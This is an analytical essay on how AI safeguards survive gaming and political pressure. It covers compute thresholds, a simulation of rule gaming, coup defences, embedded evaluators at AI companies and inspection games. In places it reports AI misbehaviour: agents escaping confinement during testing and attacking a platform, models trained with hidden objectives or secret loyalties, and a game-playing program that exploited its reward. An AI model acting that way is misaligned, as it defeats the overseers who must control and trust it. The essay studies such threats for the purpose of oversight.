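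Testing for bunching below a threshold requires a lot of data, which is a serious limitation here. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and many developers do not publish their training compute. With so few models, a handful just below the threshold could easily be there by chance. The test also cannot detect a developer that hides a model altogether.

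### When a proxy drifts from its target

Legislators use compute as an easily measured proxy for their actual concerns, such as dangerous capabilities. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock (2024) use the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule whose proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrow the idea from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming this would teach it to race. The program learned to score more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses, and it never finished the course.

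Misspecified rules can cover too little or too much. In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which the treaty did not forbid. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars accidentally covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. A safeguard that covers too much gives its opponents a good argument for repeal, even if they mainly dislike the part that works.

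A proxy can fail because people game it, as Goodhart's law describes, but it can also fail because technology improves. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. As ordinary computers got faster, the government had to keep raising the limit.

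| Year | Speed above which export controls applied (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The limit rose about 436-fold in nine years, roughly doubling each year. By the late 1990s, buyers could also link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Each machine was below the limit, so checking exports individually would have shown full compliance. The government still kept the measure until 2006. Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which the measure no longer had any significant connection to its purpose.

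Nvidia, the leading maker of advanced AI chips, adapted deliberately to more recent export controls. In October 2022 the US government began to require licences to export such chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its products to comply and sold the new versions there. The government took until October 2023 to ban those as well. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

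Winter and Bullock conclude that a compute threshold will soon cover some models that it shouldn't and miss others that it should cover. Rahman cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance each year to a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Developers are also using more compute, so more models cross any fixed threshold.

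Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, as in the EU's definition of systemic risk, should probably rise. An evaluator cannot judge whether the EU threshold is out of date without first choosing between these aims.

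Winter and Bullock suggest avoiding proxies where possible, stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing rules regularly and changing them quickly. American competition law largely avoids proxies by forbidding agreements "in restraint of trade". But such a rule leaves more to judges, and frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan and create more opportunities for lobbying. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies.

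### A simulation of firms that learn

Clear rules help honest firms comply, but they also let other firms see exactly how far they can go. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates this problem for machine-readable rules, which governments write so that software can check compliance. The parameters are invented to illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real industry.

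Each simulated market contains 80 firms. In each period, a firm picks one of seven strategies, ranging from doing much more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Conduct closer to the legal limit costs the firm less and does more harm. Firms learn from their own profits through reinforcement learning and copy successful rivals.

Let *r*ᵢ be the riskiness of firm *i*'s conduct and *θ* the legal limit. The share of the *N* firms that are just inside the limit is

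*B* = (number of firms with 0 ≤ *θ* − *r*ᵢ ≤ *ε*) / *N*.

The limit starts at 0.58 and *ε* is 0.045, so at first a firm counts as near the line if its risk is between 0.535 and 0.58. The regulator cannot see *r*ᵢ and relies on a noisy score. The simulation therefore calculates the share of firms near the line twice, once from what firms actually do and once from their scores. Under a vague rule, noise puts the scores of many firms near the line outside that range. A clearer rule makes the scores more accurate, so bunching can appear in the regulator's data even if no firm has changed its behaviour.

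The simulation compares five regimes:

| Regime | Share of firms really near the line | Share measured near the line | Harm to consumers (invented scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule that never changes | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rule that never changes | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rule that the regulator adjusts after seeing harm or bunching | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
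| Machine-readable rule with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable rule redesigned to resist gaming | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

Replacing the vague static rule with a machine-readable one raised the share of firms actually near the threshold by 4.4 percentage points, but the measured share rose by 12.2 points. An evaluator with only the regulator's data would have overestimated the change in behaviour almost threefold. In a separate test that only made the scores more accurate, the measured share rose to 0.370, while the actual share rose less, to 0.376.

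Adjusting the rule after problems appeared reduced harm a little but barely changed how many firms stayed near the limit, because firms adjusted their behavior as the limit moved. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better, but it changed the rule far more often than any other regulator, which real companies would find hard to cope with.

The redesign kept the expected number of audits the same. It randomly varied how close to the line a firm could be before facing extra scrutiny, and it triggered a review when there were signs of actual harm, even if the firm was formally compliant. Compared with the static machine-readable rule, this reduced the share of firms actually near the line by 0.032 and harm by 0.025. Most of the reduction in harm came from the harm-triggered reviews. Removing them raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation raised it only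 to 0.179. Increasing audits by a third without either feature left harm at 0.196.

About 80% of firms under the redesign still chose what the simulation classes as edge strategies, down from 87%, and use of one loophole strategy rose slightly. The reduction in bunching disappears when "near" is defined by a band of 0.080 instead of 0.045.

The main result is partly built into the simulation. Its machine-readable rules clarify the limit, but they also make firms adjust faster and copy one another more, and they affect how much harm loopholes do. The sizes of the effects are therefore no guide to real markets, and the simulated firms cannot lobby or sue. The distinction between real and measured conduct does apply to real markets. If a new reporting standard made developers' compute figures more accurate, models might seem to cluster below 10²⁵ FLOP even though no developer had changed its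 training plans. The harm check also roughly resembles the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, since both concern what the rule is meant to control rather than the number alone.

### The cost of escaping a threshold

A developer could also secretly exceed a cap or threshold. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost from a few million dollars for the lowest cap researchers have proposed to several billion for California's threshold.

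A developer would weigh those costs against what it would avoid by evading the rule. Nobody would spend billions to escape SB 53, whose penalties stop at $1 million, when complying is much cheaper. But complying with a true cap means giving up the model itself. Rahman discusses a proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues for an international ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company or government that expected a large advantage from a forbidden model might well pay a few million dollars for it. A ban therefore needs much stronger enforcement than today's thresholds, and a low rate of cheating under those thresholds would not predict the rate under a ban.

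Rahman recommends several countermeasures:

- **A register of AI chips**, with technology that verifies where each chip is. It would be highly effective against private actors and moderately effective against states, but many chips already in use cannot support location checks.
- **Rewards for whistleblowers**, modelled on an American programme for financial crime that pays 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. This could start at once, but it would do little about secret projects run by foreign governments.
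- **Registration of computing clusters by memory as well as speed.** Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of secretly passing the European threshold by about half.
- **Inspections at short notice**, together with ordinary financial investigations of large hardware purchases.

Rahman advises against restricting internet connections because doing so would place an extreme burden on everyone else. The recommended measures could, however, help a government concentrate power. A government that knows the location of every advanced chip is better placed to stop a secret project, but also to take control of the chips.

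### The dispute over compute thresholds

Ball (2024), in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, argues that compute is a poor basis for regulation. American banks face stricter rules once they hold enough capital, but they still want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that AI companies already try to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

Developers have reason to reduce their compute even without a regulatory threshold, and this is probably more important than the extra incentive the threshold creates. Suppose a developer can save $100 million by halving its compute, and doing so would also spare it $5 million in regulatory costs. The threshold increases the saving by only 5%. Compute would therefore become a worse proxy for capability even if no developer cared about the rule, and an evaluator who looked only for bunching just below the threshold would miss most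 of the problem.

Ball thinks regulators then face a bad choice. If they keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation and rely instead on existing law, voluntary technical standards and guidance on safety testing, but would accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

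Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, accept that compute is an imprecise measure of risk but recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, such as capability tests. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, in time to take precautions, and outsiders can check it afterwards. The most advanced training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Developers at the frontier also cannot easily cut their compute without losing capability.

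To deal with drift, Pistillo and colleagues propose that legislators set several thresholds, with heavier duties at each higher one, and use lower thresholds for sensitive fields. Biden's order, for example, set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Improvements after training can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in the original compute, so a regulator worried about models at 10²⁶ FLOP might set the threshold at 10²⁵ as a buffer. They also propose that the law require reviews at fixed intervals, because American agencies are more likely to carry them out when they have a clear deadline.

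Pistillo and Villalobos would close some gaps by counting later training, and the reuse of earlier models, toward the threshold. But each addition makes the total harder to calculate, and a simple total was one of compute's main attractions. Such rules can also create new thresholds that companies have a reason to stay below. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

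Both sides accept reporting at the frontier and disagree largely over whether regulators will keep the threshold up to date. So far the record supports Ball. The EU was still using its 2023 figure in April 2026, and the next president revoked the American order. But the Commission can consider factors other than compute, which partly answers the objection, because a developer cannot count on escaping the duties by staying under 10²⁵ FLOP.

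One of Ball's objections is also much weaker when the aim is to prevent an AI-driven power shift. A threshold that rises with the frontier and covers only the largest developers is a reasonable way to monitor the few companies that are furthest ahead, even though it is a poor way to find every dangerous model.

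## Institutional defences when powerful actors can change the rules

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, companies no longer needed a way around its compute threshold. Courts, legislatures and officials can sometimes stop a leader from removing a safeguard, but the leader may be able to weaken these checks too.

Institutional defences give a person or body the power to notice, delay or stop an abuse. Courts can declare an order unlawful. Legislatures write rules, control budgets and can often remove a head of government. Independent auditors look for problems that a company or ministry would prefer to hide. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive. A military can divide control of its AI systems so that nobody commands enough of them to act alone. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders, as several South Korean commanders did during a constitutional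 crisis in 2024. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says they probably prevented something much worse, and warns that AI systems in their place might have obeyed.

### When the checker depends on the person being checked

Institutional defences are the hardest safeguards to test. A software filter runs the same code whoever attacks it, but an auditor may behave differently depending on who appoints them, who pays them and who supplies their documents. The person being audited may control all three, and may also be able to replace the auditor.

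On paper, OpenAI's directors had full authority over the chief executive, and in November 2023 they used it to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. An evaluator who had read the company's rules a month earlier would have overestimated the board's ability to check the chief executive.

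Legal protection for people who check powerful actors can fail to keep them in their posts, even when a court rules their removal unlawful. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who audits a government department from inside. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night without doing so. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors.

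### The survival condition

A safeguard lasts only while removing it would cost an actor more than keeping it. Let *V* be what the actor would gain if the safeguard disappeared, *p* the amount by which an attempt would raise the chance of that happening, and *C* the cost of the attempt, including any punishment or lost support. The actor leaves the safeguard alone if

*pV* < *C*.

This has to hold for every person or group capable of removing the safeguard, and for as long as anyone needs it.

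Suppose a tax takes $5 billion a year from an AI company for ten years. Immediate repeal would be worth up to $50 billion to the company, or about $34 billion if it discounts future money at 8% a year. The gain would be smaller if the company could avoid some of the tax without repeal. A campaign that raised the chance of repeal by one percentage point could be worth up to $500 million.

The people who benefit from the tax have much less reason to defend it, because $5 billion shared equally among 130 million households is about $38 a year each. Few people would give up a weekend to protect that. A handful of companies can also organise far more easily than that many households.

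However, the tax also leaves the company with less money for lobbying. If the company earns $8 billion a year before the tax, it keeps $3 billion. That would still pay for thirty $100 million campaigns a year, so the loss hardly limits its lobbying. Each extra $1 billion of annual tax takes $1 billion from its yearly funds but adds $10 billion to what it would gain from repeal over ten years. The loss would matter more if the tax took nearly all of the company's earnings, or if it began early enough to stop the company from building up a fortune.

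For a head of government, *V* may be power itself, which has no obvious monetary value. Forethought gives several reasons why safeguards against coups might survive anyway, and most of them fit the survival condition. Removing some safeguards would hurt other powerful people, who could resist, which raises *C*. A leader gains little by scrapping a security rule that barely slows researchers down, so *V* is lower, and the leader also has a weaker excuse for scrapping it. The same reasoning counts against very strict rules, since even honest people have a reason to oppose a rule that hurts productivity. Many would-be plotters are also opportunists who would never plan a coup unless an easy chance appeared.

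*C* can fall even if the safeguard itself doesn't change. If a government replaces officials with obedient AI systems, fewer people remain who could refuse to remove the safeguard. An evaluation done before the officials are replaced will therefore overstate how well the safeguard protects afterwards.

A safeguard's past survival rate can also mislead, because people who want to abuse power tend to remove safeguards. Suppose five of 100 heads of government would misuse military AI. Four of those five remove a safeguard against misuse, while the other 95 leave it in place. The safeguard has survived in 96% of cases, but in only one of the five where it was needed.

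Safeguards can also be lost through capture, which is less visible than repeal. A captured institution stays in place but begins to serve the people it is supposed to check, usually because they influence its appointments, budget or information. Capture can be easier for a leader than repeal because there is no single vote or announcement for opponents to fight. An evaluator who counts only repealed safeguards will miss it.

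### What AI companies spend on politics

OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending soon far exceeded that. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules.

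Although these sums are large for American politics, they are small compared with what is at stake. A $125 million campaign against the hypothetical tax would pay for itself if it raised the chance of repeal by a quarter of a percentage point.

Spending is a poor measure of influence, though, and some of the money here is on opposite sides. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz found in 2009 that companies had gained more than $220 for each dollar they spent lobbying for a 2004 American tax holiday on foreign profits. But that campaign succeeded, and a company deciding whether to lobby has to allow for the many that fail. The estimate does show that *V* can be hundreds of times the cost of a successful campaign.

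### The mitigations in Forethought's proposals

Forethought's coup report recommends three kinds of mitigation: rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people the power to object. The later policy ideas apply these to government, with more emphasis on logging, audits and whistleblowers. Most of these measures address a specific route to a coup, so an evaluator can ask what a determined leader would do next. The table lists likely responses in general terms, along with the kind of evidence that would show a defence had worked.

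| Mitigation | Likely response | Evidence that the defence held |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Order a version without those limits, or change the law | The systems refuse senior leaders in tests, and no leader can obtain an unrestricted version alone |
| Contract terms that limit government use | Switch to a more willing supplier, or put pressure on the company | A company enforced a term against a government's wishes, and rival suppliers kept similar terms |
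| Audits for secret loyalties | Restrict the auditors' access or choose friendlier ones | Auditors found loyalties that testers had planted, and kept their access after an unwelcome report |
| Security that also binds senior executives | Grant exceptions to the people at the top | Staff blocked an executive's request and kept their jobs |
| Divided command over military AI | Appoint allies to all the key posts | In realistic exercises, one commander's refusal stopped the operation |
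| Military AI from several suppliers | Buy systems that all rely on the same underlying model | Inspectors traced the systems' development and found no common source |
| Wide access to advanced capabilities | Keep the best systems back on security grounds | Outsiders could do the same work as insiders at about the same time |
| Logs and audits of government AI use | Classify the records or move the work elsewhere | The logs matched independent records, such as computing bills |
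| Protection for whistleblowers | Retaliate, or leave fewer people in a position to know | Staff reported real abuses, investigators acted, and the staff kept their careers |

Laws are harder to pass than company policies but also harder to remove. Forethought points out that American rules on autonomous weapons rest on a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any point. Putting the rules into law would make them harder to drop. Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, so supporters have a regular chance to add such rules, though opponents can also use these bills to remove them.

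A government cannot rewrite a contract alone, but the wording can still leave it in control. OpenAI (2026) published language from its agreement with the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, that permits "all lawful purposes". The agreement bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department relaxed its own policy, the ban would cover fewer uses, without any breach of contract. OpenAI would still have some independent protection, because it runs the system in the cloud with its own safety software and can check how the department uses it. But many government contracts forbid the supplier to keep any data, according to Forethought, so the supplier would have trouble noticing abuse.

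Governments can also change suppliers. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department around the same time. Anthropic kept its limits as company policy, but contract limits constrain a government that can switch suppliers only as much as the next supplier's terms do.

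What auditors find depends heavily on their access. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Forethought cites, teams of auditors searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. A chief executive who wanted to hide a model's secret loyalty might therefore need only a plausible reason to withhold the data. Forethought proposes having several people review all the code and assigning different stages of development to different teams, even after AI can do the work. Each measure increases the number of accomplices a plotter needs, unless the reviewers all rely on AI systems that the plotter controls.

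Law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders, is a useful obstacle to a general who wants to arrest the legislature, but it would be much less useful against a leader whose legislature passes whatever laws the leader wants. Forethought therefore also suggests that government AI should refuse to help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that judging what undermines it would be difficult.

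### What past coups and democratic declines show

Rulers have long divided their armed forces to protect themselves, setting up presidential guards, militarised police or militias alongside the regular army. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, and it is the closest historical parallel to dividing control of military AI.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, so there are enough successes and failures to compare. Erica De Bruin studied how 110 countries organised their security forces over about fifty years. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the army with other security forces, but De Bruin found little sign that counterbalancing deterred attempts. Creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, apparently because regular officers resented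 the rival. An evaluation that assumed actors' behaviour was fixed would not predict that the safeguard itself would provoke some attacks.

The comparison probably understates the benefit, because rulers who expect a coup are more likely to build a second force. It is also hard to apply to AI, for two reasons. First, the outcome of many coups depends on whether other units believe the plotters have already won, and a second force can dispel that belief by resisting. But two AI forces built on the same model might give their commanders the same bad advice at the same moment, so separate chains of command would not guarantee independent judgements. Second, counterbalancing protects the ruler. A presidential guard that can defeat rebellious generals is just as useful to a president who wants to shut down the courts, so De Bruin's results provide little evidence about the threat from heads of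 government.

The evidence on elected leaders is more relevant to that threat and less encouraging. Many weaken the checks on their power by legal means. In 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party won 53% of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, which allowed it to amend the constitution alone. It enlarged the constitutional court from 11 judges to 15 and cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. The EU's top court ruled against the new retirement age in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the vacancies.

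Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) used yearly expert ratings of countries since 1900 to study how often democracies survive democratic decline. They found 59 episodes of substantial and sustained decline since 1993, which led to the breakdown of 36 democracies. Since 1900, only about one in five democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. Democracies with strong judicial limits on the executive were less likely to start declining and more likely to recover.

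Strong courts may well have caused some of that difference, but courts may also look strong because no leader has yet seriously tried to control them. An evaluator who applied the average success of strong courts to a leader bent on packing them would repeat the mistake of the static test. The timing of the declines is more useful evidence. Since so few stopped once they were under way, a safeguard meant to take effect after a leader has begun dismantling checks will probably come too late.

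Voters are supposed to punish politicians who undermine democracy. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this in 2020 by asking Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates, some of whom supported an undemocratic measure, such as ignoring court rulings. Those candidates lost roughly a tenth of their votes on average. That would decide a close race, but a politician with a safe majority could still win. Survey answers may also exaggerate how much people would punish their own party in a real election.

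### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 the two companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. No law required this, so the arrangement is a useful example of a check that depends on the consent of the organisation being checked.

The argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is partly technical. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had usually tested a model only shortly before its release, although some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing it or using it internally. For example, a test of the finished model could not have caught an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement during testing and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) puts the attack at more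 than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's reports from outside. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text. That counts in Anthropic's favour, although the review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal risk report.

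Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can no longer veto findings, but it can require redactions in set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what information falls into them.

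The first big assessment appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

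METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. This is plausible because the research was about how to improve models faster, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was also embarrassing to Anthropic.

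The access produced information the public would otherwise have lacked. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put AI's speed-up of research at "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but thinks Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

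OpenAI's version is narrower, although Altman too had promised evaluators employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from the evaluators and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical review of the programme.

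| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the assessment | Eleven weeks | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data, a private risk report and staff interviews | Selected models, training records and researchers | A few models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
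| What the evaluator can tell the public about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which access it requested, and what OpenAI refused |

Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This makes it harder to use employees' tips, which are often how auditors discover what to look for. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages.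 OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The evaluators' financial independence varies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

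In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the idea that METR could serve as a check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify auditors with such ties. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but banks have no power to remove their examiners.

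That objection is right about formal power, but ending the arrangement would still harm the companies. Both promised it publicly, and the evaluators' right to disclose redactions and refusals makes quiet obstruction harder. These rights raise *C* in the survival condition. They are probably enough to protect a moderately critical report. Nobody yet knows whether they would protect one that could delay a valuable model or expose a chief executive to prosecution, when *V* would be far larger. The most convincing evidence would be a company renewing the evaluators' access, on terms at least as good, after a finding that badly damaged it.

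OpenAI's board offers a partial backstop. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Not For Private Gain describes safety as the narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control when OpenAI restructured, under commitments secured by state attorneys general. The committee could therefore act on findings the public never sees, if its members are willing to confront management.

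These assessments mainly cover misaligned behaviour, the monitoring of models and the pace of research, rather than power grabs. They could perhaps reveal a secret loyalty by chance, but an executive who had ordered it would have some say over which models, records and staff the evaluators could examine.

A law could guarantee evaluators access and public funding, so that a company could no longer end the arrangement by itself. Anthropic aims to propose, by December 15, 2026, how governments might support evaluators. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on the government, which is a disadvantage if the head of that government plans to misuse a company's models.

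## Modelling the responses as an equilibrium

The survival condition applies to one actor at a time and assumes everyone else's behaviour is fixed. But a regulator that suspects cheating will inspect more often, and a developer that expects inspections will cheat less. When actors respond to one another, an evaluator can work out the equilibrium each version of a safeguard would produce and compare the results.

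### Building a model

The work has six steps:

1. List the actors whose choices could change the result.
2. Write down what each can do, and in what order they move.
3. State what each actor knows when it moves.
4. Give each actor a payoff for every outcome, meaning a number for how much it gains or loses.
5. Work out the best responses and find the equilibria.
6. Repeat this for each policy, and compare the equilibria by how well they serve the safeguard's purpose.

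The first four steps require most of the judgement. The sixth also needs care, because a policy can do well on one measure and badly on another. A working paper described by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, compares policies for the race to build artificial general intelligence. Instead of taxing or restricting resources, a government sometimes did better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remained, so that they could afford to work on safety. That may help prevent accidents, but an evaluator concerned with AI-driven power shifts would have to count the smaller number of competitors as a disadvantage.

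### An inspection game

Suppose a regulator enforces a cap on training compute. A developer that breaks the cap gains 10 if the regulator does not inspect it, and loses 40 if the regulator does. An inspection lowers the regulator's payoff by 2, but catches any breach in time to prevent harm that the regulator values at 8.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaks the cap | Developer −40, regulator −2 | Developer +10, regulator −8 |
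| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −2 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

No cell in the table is an equilibrium. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, and the inspections become a waste of money. If the regulator therefore stops, the developer breaks the cap, and the regulator wants to inspect again. The only equilibrium is one in which both are unpredictable. Let *y* be the chance of an inspection and *x* the chance of a breach. The developer is willing to do either only if a breach gains nothing on average:

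10(1 − *y*) − 40*y* = 0, so *y* = 20%.

The regulator is willing to do either only if the harm it expects to prevent equals the cost of an inspection:

8*x* = 2, so *x* = 25%.

These chances need not mean that anybody rolls dice. With many developers, a quarter of them may break the cap while the rest comply.

Now the government raises the penalty from 40 to 90. A static test that kept inspections at 20% would predict that breaches stop, since a breach would now lose the developer 10 on average. But once breaches become rare, inspections find almost nothing, so the regulator cuts them back. In the new equilibrium, inspections fall to 10% and breaches remain at 25%. With fewer inspections, uncaught breaches occur 22.5% of the time, up from 20%.

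*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) proved this result for a game between the police and motorists and applied it to regulated industries. A motorist who treats the chance of meeting the police as fixed, like the chance of rain, overlooks that the police respond to how motorists behave. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island.

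Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general formulas:

breach rate = *k*/*r*, inspection rate = *g*/*p*.

Here *k* is the cost of an inspection, *r* the value of catching a breach, *g* the gain from an uncaught breach, and *p* how much worse off the developer is if its breach is caught than if it isn't (50 in the example, because it loses 40 instead of gaining 10). Only the regulator's payoffs affect the breach rate, so Tsebelis advises governments that want fewer breaches to change inspectors' incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection to 1, perhaps with a register of where advanced chips are, would cut breaches to 12.5%.

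The result applies only if being caught is worse for a developer than complying. If the penalty is so small that a developer gains from breaking the cap even when caught, it always breaks the cap, and raising the penalty can then change its behaviour a great deal.

### Moving first and keeping one's word

So far, neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. In a leader-follower game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other learns what it is and then plays a best response. People often call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). In the earlier tax example, the government was the leader because it announced a 25% rate and kept to it, and the firm that shifted its profits was the follower.

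If the regulator commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, the developer expects to lose by breaching, so it complies. Breaches fall from 25% to zero, and the regulator's average loss falls from 2 to just over 0.4, all of it from inspections. With a penalty of 90, the regulator needs to inspect only slightly more than 10% of the time, which halves its loss. Higher penalties therefore help a regulator that can commit, even though they have no effect on breaches without commitment.

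The regulator also has to want compliance. Suppose it loses nothing from uncaught breaches and receives 8 for each one it catches, perhaps because fines fund its budget. Without commitment, the equilibrium is the same as before, with inspections at 20% and breaches at 25%, so an evaluator who saw only these rates could not tell this regulator from the earlier one. But if this regulator could commit, it would do best by inspecting slightly less than 20% of the time. Developers would then always break the cap, and the regulator would make an average profit of nearly 1.2.

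Commitment is hard because once developers comply, each inspection costs 2 and finds nothing, so the regulator is tempted to skip it. If developers expect that, the announcement has no effect, and breaches return to 25%. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem, now known as time inconsistency, is very general. The best plan to announce is often one that the policymaker will later want to abandon. In their analysis, even a well-informed, well-meaning policymaker who thinks about the whole future can do worse by always making the best choice in the current situation than by following a fixed rule.

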